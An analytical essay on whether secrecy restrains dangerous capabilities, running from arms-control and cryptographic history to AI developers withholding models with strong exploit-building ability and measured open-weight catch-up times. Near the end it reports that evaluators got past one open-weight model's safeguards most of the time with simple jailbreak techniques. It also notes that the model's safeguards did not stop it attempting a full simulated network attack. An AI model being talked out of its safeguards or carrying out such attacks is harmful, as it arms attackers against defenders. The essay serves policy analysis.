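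The ban on blinding laser weapons seems to have held, even though lasers are small, many have civilian uses, and no single authority controls them. An army could not hide its use of such a weapon for long, since doctors would see the injuries, and armies had little need for it because they already had many ways to disable an enemy. They kept the lasers they did want, including those that dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors, which the protocol allows. The 1977 ban on hostile weather modification is weaker evidence that states keep such promises, because they gave up little by signing it and would have a reason to break it if somebody found a reliable way to change the weather.

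Biological weapons meet fewer of the conditions. Much of the equipment for making them can also make vaccines or beer, so a weapons plant can look like an ordinary factory, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspectors. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969. It already had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap alternative.

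The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research and employed many of the programme's scientists. When anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Russia had inherited the programme. Some of its former scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

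So the convention did not stop the Soviet Union, the state that most wanted biological weapons and had the resources to build them. Secrecy even helped the programme, because other governments did not know about it and so did not penalise the Soviet Union. But nobody has shown that the Soviet Union used the weapons in a war, and most other states seem to have kept their promise. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons has slowed their spread, at least for now.

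States also banned chemical weapons, but this time they created an inspectorate. In July 2023 it confirmed that member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack that killed hundreds of people, but inspectors later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

Kemp told MIT News that only a few dictators had built chemical weapons, and that other countries had shunned those dictators until their regimes collapsed. He hoped for a similar norm against nuclear weapons. The history of chemical weapons supports this hope less than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union held the largest stockpiles, and Iraq received Western support in the 1980s while using poison gas against Iran.

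### Restraints on people who already know

These cases offer little support for the idea that ignorance restrains states. Swedish physicists had studied bomb design in detail, and the armies that gave up blinding lasers already had prototypes, so keeping the science secret would not have affected their decisions. The cases also count against the claim that people will inevitably turn a known capability into a weapon, since some states have been able to build a nuclear bomb for decades and have not done so.

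Occasionally people who have a weapon don't use it because they are wrong about how their enemies could retaliate. During the Second World War, Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent the Allies did not have, but never used it in battle. Historians give several reasons, one of which is that Hitler's chemical adviser, Otto Ambros, told him in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too.

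Secrecy can still make the other restraints more effective. If it delays a state's bomb by five years, allies have five more years to offer protection or threaten sanctions, and the government that wanted the bomb may lose power. South Korea's cancelled purchase similarly kept the material out of reach while the United States applied pressure, though it did not remove the country's interest in a bomb.

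### Why small groups are harder to restrain

Most of these restraints depend on a state having something to lose. A government has territory that others can attack, trade they can cut off and allies who can leave. It also lasts long enough to care about its reputation, and diplomats know whom to talk to. A small group may have none of these things, and others may not know it exists until it acts.

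Suppose treaties, alliances and threats persuade 95% of those who could build a weapon not to. If forty states could build it, that leaves two, which intelligence agencies can watch closely. If a hundred thousand groups could build it, that leaves five thousand. Those who remain are also the hardest to persuade, because the restraints work best on actors who are cautious or have a lot to lose. Sandberg similarly writes that large groups of people always contain some outliers.

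Some groups do not adopt a weapon they know how to build because they would have to reorganise to use it. Suicide bombing costs little, but Horowitz argues that it demands large changes in how a group recruits and operates. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA, both of which had long succeeded with other methods, did not adopt it, whereas al-Qaeda did. An established group's habits and layers of leadership can block a new tactic, while a group formed specifically to use that tactic has no such changes to make.

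States can also restrain groups within their own borders. In April 2004, two months after Khan's televised confession, the United Nations Security Council required every country to outlaw attempts by non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These laws work only where the police can enforce them. Investigators can look for the uranium and the building full of centrifuges that enrichment requires, but they would have almost nothing to look for if a bomb could be made from metal and glass, as Bostrom imagines.

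## Secret designs as a form of security, and secrets that lasted

Like governments, makers of locks and ciphers have often relied on secrecy, trying to protect their customers by hiding how their products work. Engineers call protection that depends on such secrecy "security through obscurity", usually as an insult. Its record is poor, but a few methods have stayed secret from determined rivals for decades or even centuries.

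### Keys and designs

During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French marshal Louis-Gabriel Suchet and used it to help the Spanish retake the towns of Lérida and Mequinenza. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs recalled the theft in *La cryptographie militaire* in 1883, when the French War Ministry was apparently thinking of replacing its code book. The second of his six requirements for a military cipher, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

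Only the key has to stay secret. A key is a short piece of information, such as a word or a number, that the correspondents choose and can change. The system is everything else, including the tables, dictionaries and machines. Kerckhoffs worried less about traitors than about how many people would have to hold the secret. If every commander carried a secret code book, the enemy could capture one in any engagement, so in practice only the most senior generals could use encryption. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

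Some officers thought a breakable cipher was good enough, because an order in the field needs to stay secret for only three or four hours. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to rescue him. An enemy who had worked out one message could also immediately read every later message in the same key.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon adopted the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), and cryptographers now shorten it to "the enemy knows the system". Shannon admitted that real codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but also "in the long run realistic", because anyone who uses a system must expect others to find it out eventually.

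Shannon also pointed out that a codebreaker who is unsure of the system can treat it as an extra part of the key. This gives a way to estimate how much security a secret design adds. If an attacker has a thousand equally likely designs to try, hiding the right one multiplies the work by at most a thousand. Making the key ten bits longer multiplies it by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and users can replace those bits after a leak. A secret design adds more security if the attacker cannot even list the candidates, but then nobody can calculate how much. *Security by Obscurity*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives this uncertainty as one reason to prefer secret keys. The other is that different users can have different keys, so a leak affects only some of them.

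Secrecy also keeps out people who would find the flaws and report them. Kerckhoffs tells of a Sunday when the War Ministry received an encrypted dispatch while the official in charge of its ciphers was away. The minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try it without the key, and the son read it within hours.

However, publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone competent will examine it. The Heartbleed bug remained in public code for about two years, and Ablon and Bogart found that flaws lasted almost as long in open-source software as in closed software. An organisation with enough experts may also be able to test a design without outsiders. The NSA designed a cipher called Skipjack in secret and published it in 1998. Academic researchers soon found an attack on a slightly shortened version, but not on the full cipher.

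### Locks, cards and radios

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition and announced that he could open the best English locks. One was the detector lock, which Jeremiah Chubb had patented in 1818. A convict who had once made locks was offered a pardon and £100 to open it and failed after trying for two or three months, but Hobbs opened it in 25 minutes. The other was Joseph Bramah's lock, patented in 1784. Bramah's firm had displayed one in its window for decades and offered 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs picked it in 51 hours, spread over 16 days.

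Both designs were public, so only ignorance of their flaws had protected the locks, one for 33 years and the other for 67. Customers bore the risk, since they could not know whether a thief had already learned what Hobbs knew. Some people complained that he was teaching burglars their trade. An 1853 book on locks, based partly on his material, replied that burglars already knew more about it than honest people could teach them. That may have been true of the Chubb lock, but the Bramah lock took Hobbs 51 hours to pick, and few burglars would have that long. Both firms later improved their locks. Within a few years another American, Linus Yale Jr., had picked the lock that Hobbs was in London to sell.

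The manufacturer of the Mifare Classic card, later called NXP, kept the card's cipher secret for about thirteen years. The card went on sale in 1994, and by 2008 about 200 million were in use, including London's Oyster travel cards and passes to Dutch government buildings. In December 2007 researchers in Berlin presented part of the cipher, which they had worked out from the chip, and in March 2008 a team at Radboud University in the Netherlands announced that it could copy the cards.

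NXP went to court to stop the Radboud team from publishing. In July 2008 a Dutch judge refused to block publication, partly because any harm came from selling a flawed chip rather than from describing it. The secrecy had mostly harmed the buyers, who had built ticket gates and door locks around a cipher that no outside expert could check. They needed years to replace the cards, but could have changed a leaked key much faster.

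Police, ambulance services, ports and pipeline operators around the world use a radio standard called TETRA, which the European standards body ETSI issued in 1995. Only approved manufacturers that signed non-disclosure agreements could see its encryption algorithms. The algorithms stayed secret for more than twenty years, until Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted them from an ordinary Motorola radio. They found five vulnerabilities, two of them critical, which they described in *All cops are broadcasting*. They waited more than a year before publishing so that the organisations responsible could prepare.

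One of the algorithms, intended for general use worldwide, was deliberately weak. Zetter, in *Standards Body Considers Uncloaking Secret Encryption Algorithms*, reports that Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the group responsible, said the group had weakened it as a condition of export. ETSI rejects the word "backdoor" and cites export controls, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. The same kind of controls had led to Netscape's weak export browser in the 1990s. Unlike the people who bought and used these radios, Netscape's foreign customers could find out how short their keys were.

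Meijer and colleagues think that hostile states probably already had the algorithms. They note that someone could have found one of the most severe flaws without seeing the secret parts of TETRA, and they suspect that the secrecy had discouraged researchers from looking. If so, secrecy slowed the search, but mainly among people who obey the law and want to publish.

ETSI decided to publish the algorithms in November 2023. It had advised worried users to add a layer of end-to-end encryption. In August 2025, the same researchers reported that at least one version of that layer was also much weaker than its users had reason to believe (Schneier, 2025, *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios*).

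### What attackers and defenders learn

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, concluded that secrecy usually gives only a false sense of security. Armies have long believed the opposite. The law professor Peter Swire tried to reconcile the two views in 2004 by asking how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises the result, which has four cases:

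| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source: disclose |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: tell selected people |

Disclosing a defense helps attackers less if they can learn about it by attacking. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft, Swire (2001) describes a path with a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may stop the first trespasser, but the next one will walk around it. The defender can dig new pits between attacks, which makes each attack like the first. A trespasser can pass a hidden camera many times, however, without learning that it exists.

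Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, notes that Swire's model ranks such factors as high or low without giving numbers. A calculation shows why repetition matters so much. If each attack has a chance *L* of revealing the secret, the secret survives *N* attacks with probability (1 − *L*)^*N*. If *L* is 1%, the secret has a 90% chance of surviving ten attacks on a fort, but only a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand attacks on a program. For the camera, *L* is close to zero, so even a thousand visits may reveal nothing.

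TETRA fits mostly in the open-source case. Anyone could buy a radio and experiment on it privately for as long as they liked. If Meijer and colleagues are right about hostile states, disclosure gave the most capable attackers little. It helped the defenders a great deal, because they were thousands of separate organisations with no common commander to warn them discreetly. Disclosure also helped less capable attackers, which was a good reason to give the manufacturers time to prepare.

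The codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England were in the opposite position. During the Second World War they read much of the traffic that Germany encrypted with its Enigma machines. Revealing this publicly would have greatly helped the Germans, who could have changed the machines, without helping Allied commanders, who already received the decrypted messages through military channels. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an improved Enigma for reasons other than a leak, and Bletchley could not read their messages for about ten months.

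The Germans could not easily discover that Enigma had been broken, because reading an intercepted message leaves no mark on it. Before attacking a convoy they had learned of from Enigma, the British often sent an aircraft to "discover" it, so that the enemy would blame the aircraft. Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered several inquiries into his submarine losses, and each time his experts concluded that Enigma was secure. Britain kept the secret after the war, and most of the world learned of it only in 1974, from a book by a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham.

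Bletchley kept its secret from Germany, where secrecy mattered most during the war, even though about 9,000 people worked there at its peak. Most of them knew only their own small part of the work, and strict rules forbade them to discuss it even with one another. The Soviet Union, then an ally, still learned the secret because one of the staff, John Cairncross, passed it decrypted messages.

CITP argues that cryptographers and soldiers disagree less than Swire suggests. Both keep secrets, but cryptographers can choose which ones, whereas a navy can protect a troopship only by hiding its route. The post compares the route to a secret algorithm, but it is more like a key, since the navy can choose a new route for every voyage. This may be why such secrets work. The people who kept Bletchley's secret could not replace it, so they had to do much more to protect it.

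### A weapon and a medical instrument

The secret of Greek fire lasted far longer. Byzantine ships sprayed this burning liquid at enemy vessels from about 672, and it helped save Constantinople from two Arab sieges. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII told his son never to give it to foreigners, whatever they offered. Only a few people seem to have known how to make it. The Bulgarians captured 36 of the spraying devices and a stock of the liquid in 812, but there is no sign that they managed to use them.

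Historians believe the liquid was based on petroleum, but nobody today knows exactly how the Byzantines made it. The Byzantines may have forgotten the recipe themselves, since accounts of the siege of 1204, when crusaders took Constantinople, do not mention the weapon. The secret restrained rivals less than its long survival suggests, because Arab armies had part of the same capability from their own petroleum-based fire weapons. The Byzantines may also have had better access to suitable oil, an advantage that would not have depended on secrecy.

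One family of surgeons kept the obstetric forceps, which can deliver a baby stuck in the birth canal, secret for about a century. Peter Chamberlen, the son of a French Protestant refugee in England, probably invented them in the early 1600s. According to the usual account, the Chamberlens brought the instrument to the house in a large gilded box, sent everyone else out of the room and blindfolded the mother.

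Other doctors knew that the family had a secret method. In the early 1670s Hugh Chamberlen wrote in the preface to a medical book that he, his father and his brothers could deliver babies whom others could not save, and he apologised for not explaining how. He had already tried to sell the method in Paris, where a leading obstetrician tested him with an almost impossible case, and the woman died. Heisenberg and his colleagues learned enough from news of the atomic bomb to correct their physics within days, but other doctors could work out very little from knowing that the Chamberlens had succeeded.

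Around 1720 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfyn showed a similar instrument to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, apparently without having seen the Chamberlens' version. The English doctor Edmund Chapman described the forceps in print in 1733, and soon many doctors were using and improving them. The Chamberlens had become rich, while women outside their practice and their babies had died in births they might have survived with forceps. Nobody can say how many would have been saved, because forceps also cause injuries when used by unskilled people.

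### The cost of secret patents

Daniel Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured what was lost by keeping a much larger set of secrets. A patent normally makes an invention public in return for a temporary monopoly. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. By June 1945 the office had issued more than 11,000 such orders, on about one application in 25, for inventions including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who disobeyed risked two years in prison. On November 30, 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the orders at once, except for those on atomic energy and a few other subjects.

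The sudden end made it possible to study the effects. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross compared secret patents filed early in the war, which typically stayed secret for years, with those filed near its end, which stayed secret for months. He measured each group against other patents from the same field and year, and used later citations to gauge how much other inventors built on each patent.

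Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940. The 1940 patents had been kept secret longer, which apparently delayed follow-on invention. The difference appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded, so other inventors had lost time but had not permanently overlooked the ideas. Gross found no such effect for government research contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners.

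Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. Small firms were the most affected. About 10% of the new terms from ordinary chemical patents appeared in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, though other wartime secrecy rules also contributed. Gross took 1,143 new word stems from the titles of wartime patents and tracked them through later patents and millions of scanned books. Terms from secret patents became more common only from 1945 onward. This is good evidence about what American readers could learn, but weaker evidence about spies, who do not publish, and foreign engineers, who might have used other words.

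The United States still issues such orders. Under rules in the Federal Register (2025), the Patent Office must impose one when the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counted 5,792 in force in 2018. New orders are much rarer than in wartime. Gross's figures for 2005 to 2015 work out to about one new order for every 5,000 applications.

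### Could a widely sought capability stay secret?

Where secrets lasted, few people knew the whole method, few outsiders were searching in the right place, and the product did not reveal how it worked. Thousands of people can work on a secret project, as they did at Bletchley, if almost none of them sees the whole. The Mifare card and the TETRA radio did not meet the last condition, because their makers put the secret inside every device they sold.

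When many people want a capability, the hardest condition to meet for keeping it secret is that outsiders aren't searching for it. If a hundred times as many people had been independently looking for something like the forceps, a secret that lasted a century might have lasted about a year. GCHQ shared public-key cryptography with very few people and sold no product that could reveal it, but outsiders matched its work within years of taking up the problem. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 are similar, since two companies had already found them separately.

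The other conditions are easier to meet. A project that needs thousands of specialists can divide the work so that few of them understand all of it, although Gross's results suggest that separating the specialists slows their work. A holder can also sell a service and keep the method secret, as the Chamberlens did when they charged for deliveries but kept their forceps hidden. A state can conceal a means of spying for a long time because using it leaves few traces. A weapon meant to frighten an enemy is harder to hide, because the enemy has to know that it exists.

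Even a well-hidden method of spying may not restrain the strongest rivals. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and read the messages of many of its customers. Suspicions circulated for decades, but reporters revealed the full story only in 2020. More than 120 countries bought the machines, but the Soviet Union and China never did.

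The known cases probably understate how long secrets last, because they leave out secrets that nobody has exposed. Patent records suggest there may be many of these. By 1979 the Patent Office had granted only three-quarters of the secret wartime applications that Gross identified. Inventors had abandoned some of the rest, and the government was still holding the others. Two applications on cryptography became public only in 2000.

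But a rival who discovers a secret may keep quiet about it, which makes the secret seem to have lasted longer than it did. TETRA's algorithms went unpublished for twenty-odd years, but a foreign intelligence service may have had them for most of that time. A historian writing in 1970 could easily have listed Enigma as an unbroken cipher, and many of the German officers who had used it would have agreed.

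## Withholding powerful AI models to buy time

An AI developer that considers a new model too dangerous for general use can keep it on its own servers and choose who may use it. This is unlikely to keep the model's capabilities from rivals for as long as Britain kept its reading of Enigma secret. Rivals usually know that the model exists and roughly what it can do, because the developer has announced it, and some are already building something similar. Withholding a model therefore delays the spread of its capabilities, and the value of the delay depends on what defenders do in that time.

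### The lead-time test

Let *L* be the lead time and *R* the time defenders need to make repairs. If *L* is greater than *R*, withholding protects everyone, because defenders finish before anyone else can attack. Otherwise, the world is vulnerable for *R* − *L* instead of *R*.

Suppose a developer has a six-month lead. If the repairs take three months, defenders finish with three months to spare, and a longer lead would not help them. If the repairs take two years, attackers have eighteen months in which some systems are still vulnerable.

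A six-month lead can remove more than a quarter of the exposure during a two-year repair effort, because most repairs happen gradually. If defenders repair the same number of systems every month and have no lead, the average system is vulnerable for 12 months. With the lead, they repair a quarter of the systems before any attacker arrives, and the rest are vulnerable for an average of nine months. The average over all systems is then 6.75 months, a 44% reduction. The benefit is larger if defenders repair the most important systems first.

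The lead starts when the developer obtains the capability, but defenders may not learn of it until much later. If a developer has a six-month lead and spends two months on private tests, defenders get only four months. Defenders also need something to repair, and there was very little to repair in the first well-known case of an AI developer withholding a model.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in fluent English for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released the next in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, on November 5.

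In August, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released the first public replication of the largest model. They said anyone could reproduce it for about $50,000 in computing. OpenAI said that month that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Researchers used the time to work on detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's own detector recognised the largest model's output about 95% of the time, which the company thought was not accurate enough to rely on alone. In November it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That might mean the delay worked, the model was never very dangerous, or nobody noticed the misuse. No update could make readers immune to false but fluent text, so there was no *R* for the lead to exceed. OpenAI mainly gained some experience of releasing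 a model in stages.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Software flaws suit the test better because programmers can fix them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help.

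Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability, so it gave selected defenders early access through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access. Its dozens of members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, according to CFR's *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point for AI*.

Fasano and colleagues say that the programme's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), also gathered evidence from outside Anthropic. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.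 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, whose code other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI warns that money may explain much of the surge in discovered flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for as much searching. The evidence for a leap in capability is stronger for building exploits. On an index of about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure that skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

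The restriction probably did little to stop attackers from finding flaws, since they could already use other models for that. But it denied them a tool that was much better at turning flaws into working attacks and at telling real flaws from false alarms. A flaw that a Glasswing member found was not necessarily fixed, so the 10,000 is not a count of systems made safe.

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was short. CFR cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. That model roughly matched an early version of Mythos Preview on cyber tests, though Epoch AI found that the version Glasswing members received was much better at building exploits. GPT-5.5 is also a closed model, and its launch caused no catastrophe. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their best models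 for exploiting flaws.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

For many defenders, the lead that matters ends when an open-weight model matches frontier models, because a developer can't monitor or recall an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the institute's first public estimate of that lead.

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems that a data analyst might solve to ones for experts with more than ten years' experience. It also had them attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

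On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models from January to September 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's.

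The open-weight models were cheaper too. A long run in the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

The network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It also cautioned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon an open-weight model would repeat the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

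Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not repeat it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of the model on the simulated network and on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit for each of 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average score.

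| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests. Kimi K3 never managed to run any code the attacker likes on the target, which is the most serious result on ExploitBench. The leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, and its own safeguards did not stop it from trying.

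### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

The first reports of a model matching Mythos came in June. SecureWorld's *Alert* described tests in which GLM-5.2 detected vulnerabilities roughly as well as Mythos. But older models were already good at detection, and GLM-5.2's low score on ExploitBench suggests that it was far behind at building exploits.

A stronger candidate, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, followed within weeks. Z.ai announced it on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting flaws, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

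In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). By that measure, defenders had just under five months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was nearly as good. Anthropic had an interest in showing that a competitor's unrestricted model was dangerous, so tests by others are stronger evidence.

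Those tests disagree. AsiaOne reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to estimate the longer lag, which points to January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had found for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but probably not across the whole range of cyber skills.

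Open-weight models only partly matched Mythos Preview, but they did so sooner than the trend implied. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend and open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind it, catching up should have taken 11 to 14 months, until the spring of 2027. Defenders who expected the size of the leap to give them more time would have overestimated how long they had.

Open-weight models lag less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the overall gap at an average of four months since January 2026. Developers can deliberately widen the gap in hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that in October Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish.

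### How followers catch up

A rival can train a comparable model with its own chips, data and methods. It can distill a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers. Or it can steal the stronger model's weights and get the whole capability at once.

Withholding a model does little to slow developers who train their own, and more developers can afford to do so as costs fall. It does hamper distillation, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on exploits. But withholding a model also makes theft more attractive, because stealing the model is the only quick way to get it.

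A follower that has caught up must decide whether to release its model. Many developers consider the marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what people can already do with other models. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, for example, it trained a version for misuse to see how dangerous they could become. It reported that this version added little in biology to what existing open-weight models could do, and that this finding contributed to its decision to release the gpt-oss models.

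This reasoning is sound for a single release. If thousands of people have already downloaded an equally dangerous model, withholding another protects almost nobody. But each release raises the level against which developers judge the next one. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available. Each can truthfully call the added risk small, but after all ten releases the danger is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times what it was.

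The least cautious developer also sets the standard for the others, much as the most optimistic of many people who share a secret decides whether it comes out. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Measuring every release against a baseline from a fixed date would at least show how far the danger had risen, but it would not give any one developer a reason to hold back alone, because its rivals' models would still be available.

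### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Repairing the cryptography that protects the internet takes much longer than repairing a browser. When Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses each had found, on December 5, 2026, they had already been working with the US government for some time and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On December 2, the National Security Agency had urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should resist quantum computers.

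The companies withheld their methods, did not say which algorithms were weak, and tightened security around their most capable models. The tighter security makes sense even if the findings are safe from theft, because someone who stole the right model might be able to find the weaknesses again.

Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards. Their new deadline is the middle of 2027, just under seven months after the announcement, though critical systems will move sooner. That is about as long as the longest recent estimates of the open-weight lag. The comparison is rough, because those estimates come from hacking tests on public models and the lead began before the announcement. If the comparison holds, the companies would finish only just before open-weight models catch up.

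For most other organisations, *R* is far longer. In 2024 NIST proposed allowing until 2035 to phase out the older public-key methods, because so many devices and programs depend on them. A small company also has to wait for its suppliers. No AI developer could plausibly have a lead long enough to cover all of this, although defenders can still protect the most important systems first. The lead may also be short, since a third developer could find what two have already found separately.

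Anthropic could start the repairs to critical software by contacting a few dozen firms, whereas changing the cryptography of the whole internet requires millions of organisations to act, and they need a reason. The announcement gave them one, but rivals also learned from it that the weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. Leaving out the names of the algorithms makes the rivals' search harder, but it also keeps defenders with limited staff from knowing which systems to move first.

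The week before, Anthropic had published in full other AI-assisted findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the new attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten any system now in use. Publishing it gave attackers almost nothing they could use and showed designers of new systems where to leave a larger margin of safety.

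Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when defenders need time. But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. An adversary might find the same weaknesses while legitimate researchers held back. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument to defend their tests. Both companies have something to gain from continued research, as does Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

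The lead-time test supports Goldwasser if an adversary would find a weakness on the same date whatever anyone else did. The earlier defenders find it, the earlier they can start repairs, so they only lose time if they stop looking. But AI developers also build the tools that make such discoveries easier. If rivals copy their methods or steal their models, faster progress at the leading companies helps the adversary find the weakness sooner too. Searching for weaknesses with an existing model is therefore easier to justify than hurrying to build a more capable one.

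### Whether a few months are worth having

People who think withholding is futile can point to GLM-5.3, which arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview with much weaker protections. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. A determined attacker who could not use Mythos Preview in April had a fairly good substitute by September.

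Restricting access also keeps the model from many defenders. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, not just a few companies with closed models. This is a serious objection, because volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone else relies on. The model's developer can partly address it by giving more defenders access, but each new user might misuse the model or leak what it finds.

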